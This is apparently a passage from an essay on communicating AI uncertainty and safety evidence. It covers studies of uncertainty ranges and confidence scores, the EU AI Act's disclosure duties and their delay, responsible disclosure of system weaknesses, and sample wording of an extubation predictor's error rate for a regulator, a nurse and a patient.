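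In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when the researchers expressed it in words, without a numerical range. This is a good reason for companies to publish ranges, although the experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures and did not involve medical decisions.

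A confidence score for each prediction can also help. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people guessed whether a person's income was above a threshold, with advice from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them rely on it when it was likely to be right, but their final decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the AI did not. Doctors may do better because they can examine the patient.

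Experiments on labels show why it matters what researchers measure. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) tested a "drug facts box", a table of a medicine's benefits and harms, on about 230 American adults. The box improved decisions. Of those who saw it, 68 per cent chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the usual small print.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about a certification label for AI. The label increased their trust and willingness to use the AI. But the survey did not compare good systems with bad ones, so it cannot show whether the label helped people tell them apart, and a label that increases trust in every product may do harm.

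### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a provider must supply instructions with every high-risk system. These must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand and that is relevant to them, which is close to Grice's maxims. Their contents include:

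- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and anything known that could reduce it;
- risks that could arise from proper use or from foreseeable misuse;
- how well it works for particular groups, where appropriate;
- any changes that the provider has planned in advance; and
- the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance the system needs.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital, as the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

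Patients are entitled to less information. A deployer must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about jobs, education and credit. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI medical devices count as high-risk by a different route, as products already covered by other EU safety laws. The duty therefore does not normally apply to an extubation predictor, although rules on medical consent may still require the doctor to mention it. Even where the duty applies, the deployer only has to say that it is using AI and does not have to say how often the AI is wrong.

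None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices under the later date, a year after the original deadline. It adds that a company may keep selling, without meeting the new duties, a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, unless it changes the design significantly.

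The duties may also shrink, because the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows the Commission to limit particular duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The trade body MedTech Europe wanted medical devices to follow only the existing device laws, but this was not adopted, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

Article 13 of the Act requires instructions that deployers can understand, but it does not require the provider to test whether deployers understand them. A test like the one for the drug facts box would be a modest addition.

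### Secrecy and security

Companies have some good reasons to withhold parts of a safety case. A competitor might copy a product if it knew enough about the training data, and an attacker could use a list of the system's weak points. The AI Act's rules on what companies in a supply chain must tell one another leave protections for trade secrets and confidential business information in place (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

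Most of what users need is not sensitive in either way. A hospital needs to know how often the predictor fails for patients with lung disease, but it does not need the weights. The failure rate would not help a rival build a better model, so a company that calls it a trade secret is probably protecting its sales.

Deciding what to disclose is harder when attackers could exploit the weakness. Suppose testers find that a car's detector misses pedestrians in low sun, and also misses anyone wearing a jacket with a certain printed pattern. Road users and authorities should hear about the low-sun problem immediately, because they can take precautions. Publishing the pattern before engineers fix the detector would mostly help attackers. The company could tell the regulator and an independent assessor about the pattern immediately, and publish it after the repair or by a fixed date, as security researchers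 often do with software flaws. Without a date, the company could keep the weakness secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

### One claim for three readers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer has run its extubation predictor at five hospitals with the estimates hidden from staff. The study covered 1,000 patients who had passed the breathing test, received a high estimate and had the tube removed. Twenty of them needed a new tube within 48 hours. Sixty of the 1,000 had severe lung disease, and three of those sixty needed a new tube.

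A regulator could read:

> Among adults who have passed the required breathing test and receive a high estimate from version 3.1, at most 3 per cent need a new tube within 48 hours of extubation. When the predictor was tested, 20 of 1,000 such patients did (one-sided 95 per cent upper limit 2.9 per cent). The evidence does not support this limit for patients with severe lung disease (3 of 60, upper limit 12 per cent). Doctors did not see the estimates, so the test did not measure the effect of using the predictor.

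A nurse could read:

> In a test, about 2 in every 100 patients with a high estimate needed a new tube within 48 hours. We are fairly sure that the true number is no more than 3. It may be much higher for patients with severe lung disease. In the test, 3 of 60 needed a new tube, but 60 is too few to be sure. Watch every patient as closely as you would without the predictor. Ignore the estimate if the patient has not passed the breathing test. We do not yet know whether using the predictor makes extubation safer.

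A doctor could tell a patient who does not have severe lung disease:

> I think you are ready to breathe without the tube. A computer program that compares you with earlier patients also rates your chances as good, but it can be wrong, and so can I. Out of every 100 patients like you, about 2 needed the tube again within two days. We are fairly sure the true number is no more than 3. A nurse will watch you closely, and we can put the tube back if you need it. We do not yet know whether the program makes this decision safer.

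All three versions give the same rate, the same limit and the same gap in the evidence. "Fairly sure" is less exact than the 95 per cent it replaces, but does not claim more certainty. The doctor does not mention lung disease because this patient does not have it. If he did, the doctor would have to tell him that 3 of 60 patients with lungs like his needed the tube again, and that nobody knows the risk very precisely.

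The hospital can then check whether the explanations work. It could ask nurses how many of the next 100 patients with high estimates are likely to need a new tube, and what they would do if a patient who had failed the breathing test got a high estimate. If 30 nurses, chosen at random, all answer correctly, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about one in ten of its nurses would answer incorrectly. The hospital should also show nurses realistic cases that include wrong estimates, since a nurse may remember the figures and still trust the program too much.

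With the patient, the doctor can use teach-back, asking him to explain the decision in his own words. He can't speak with the tube in, but he may be able to write, and his family can answer too. If they say the computer has promised he will be fine, she needs to explain the decision again before she removes the tube.
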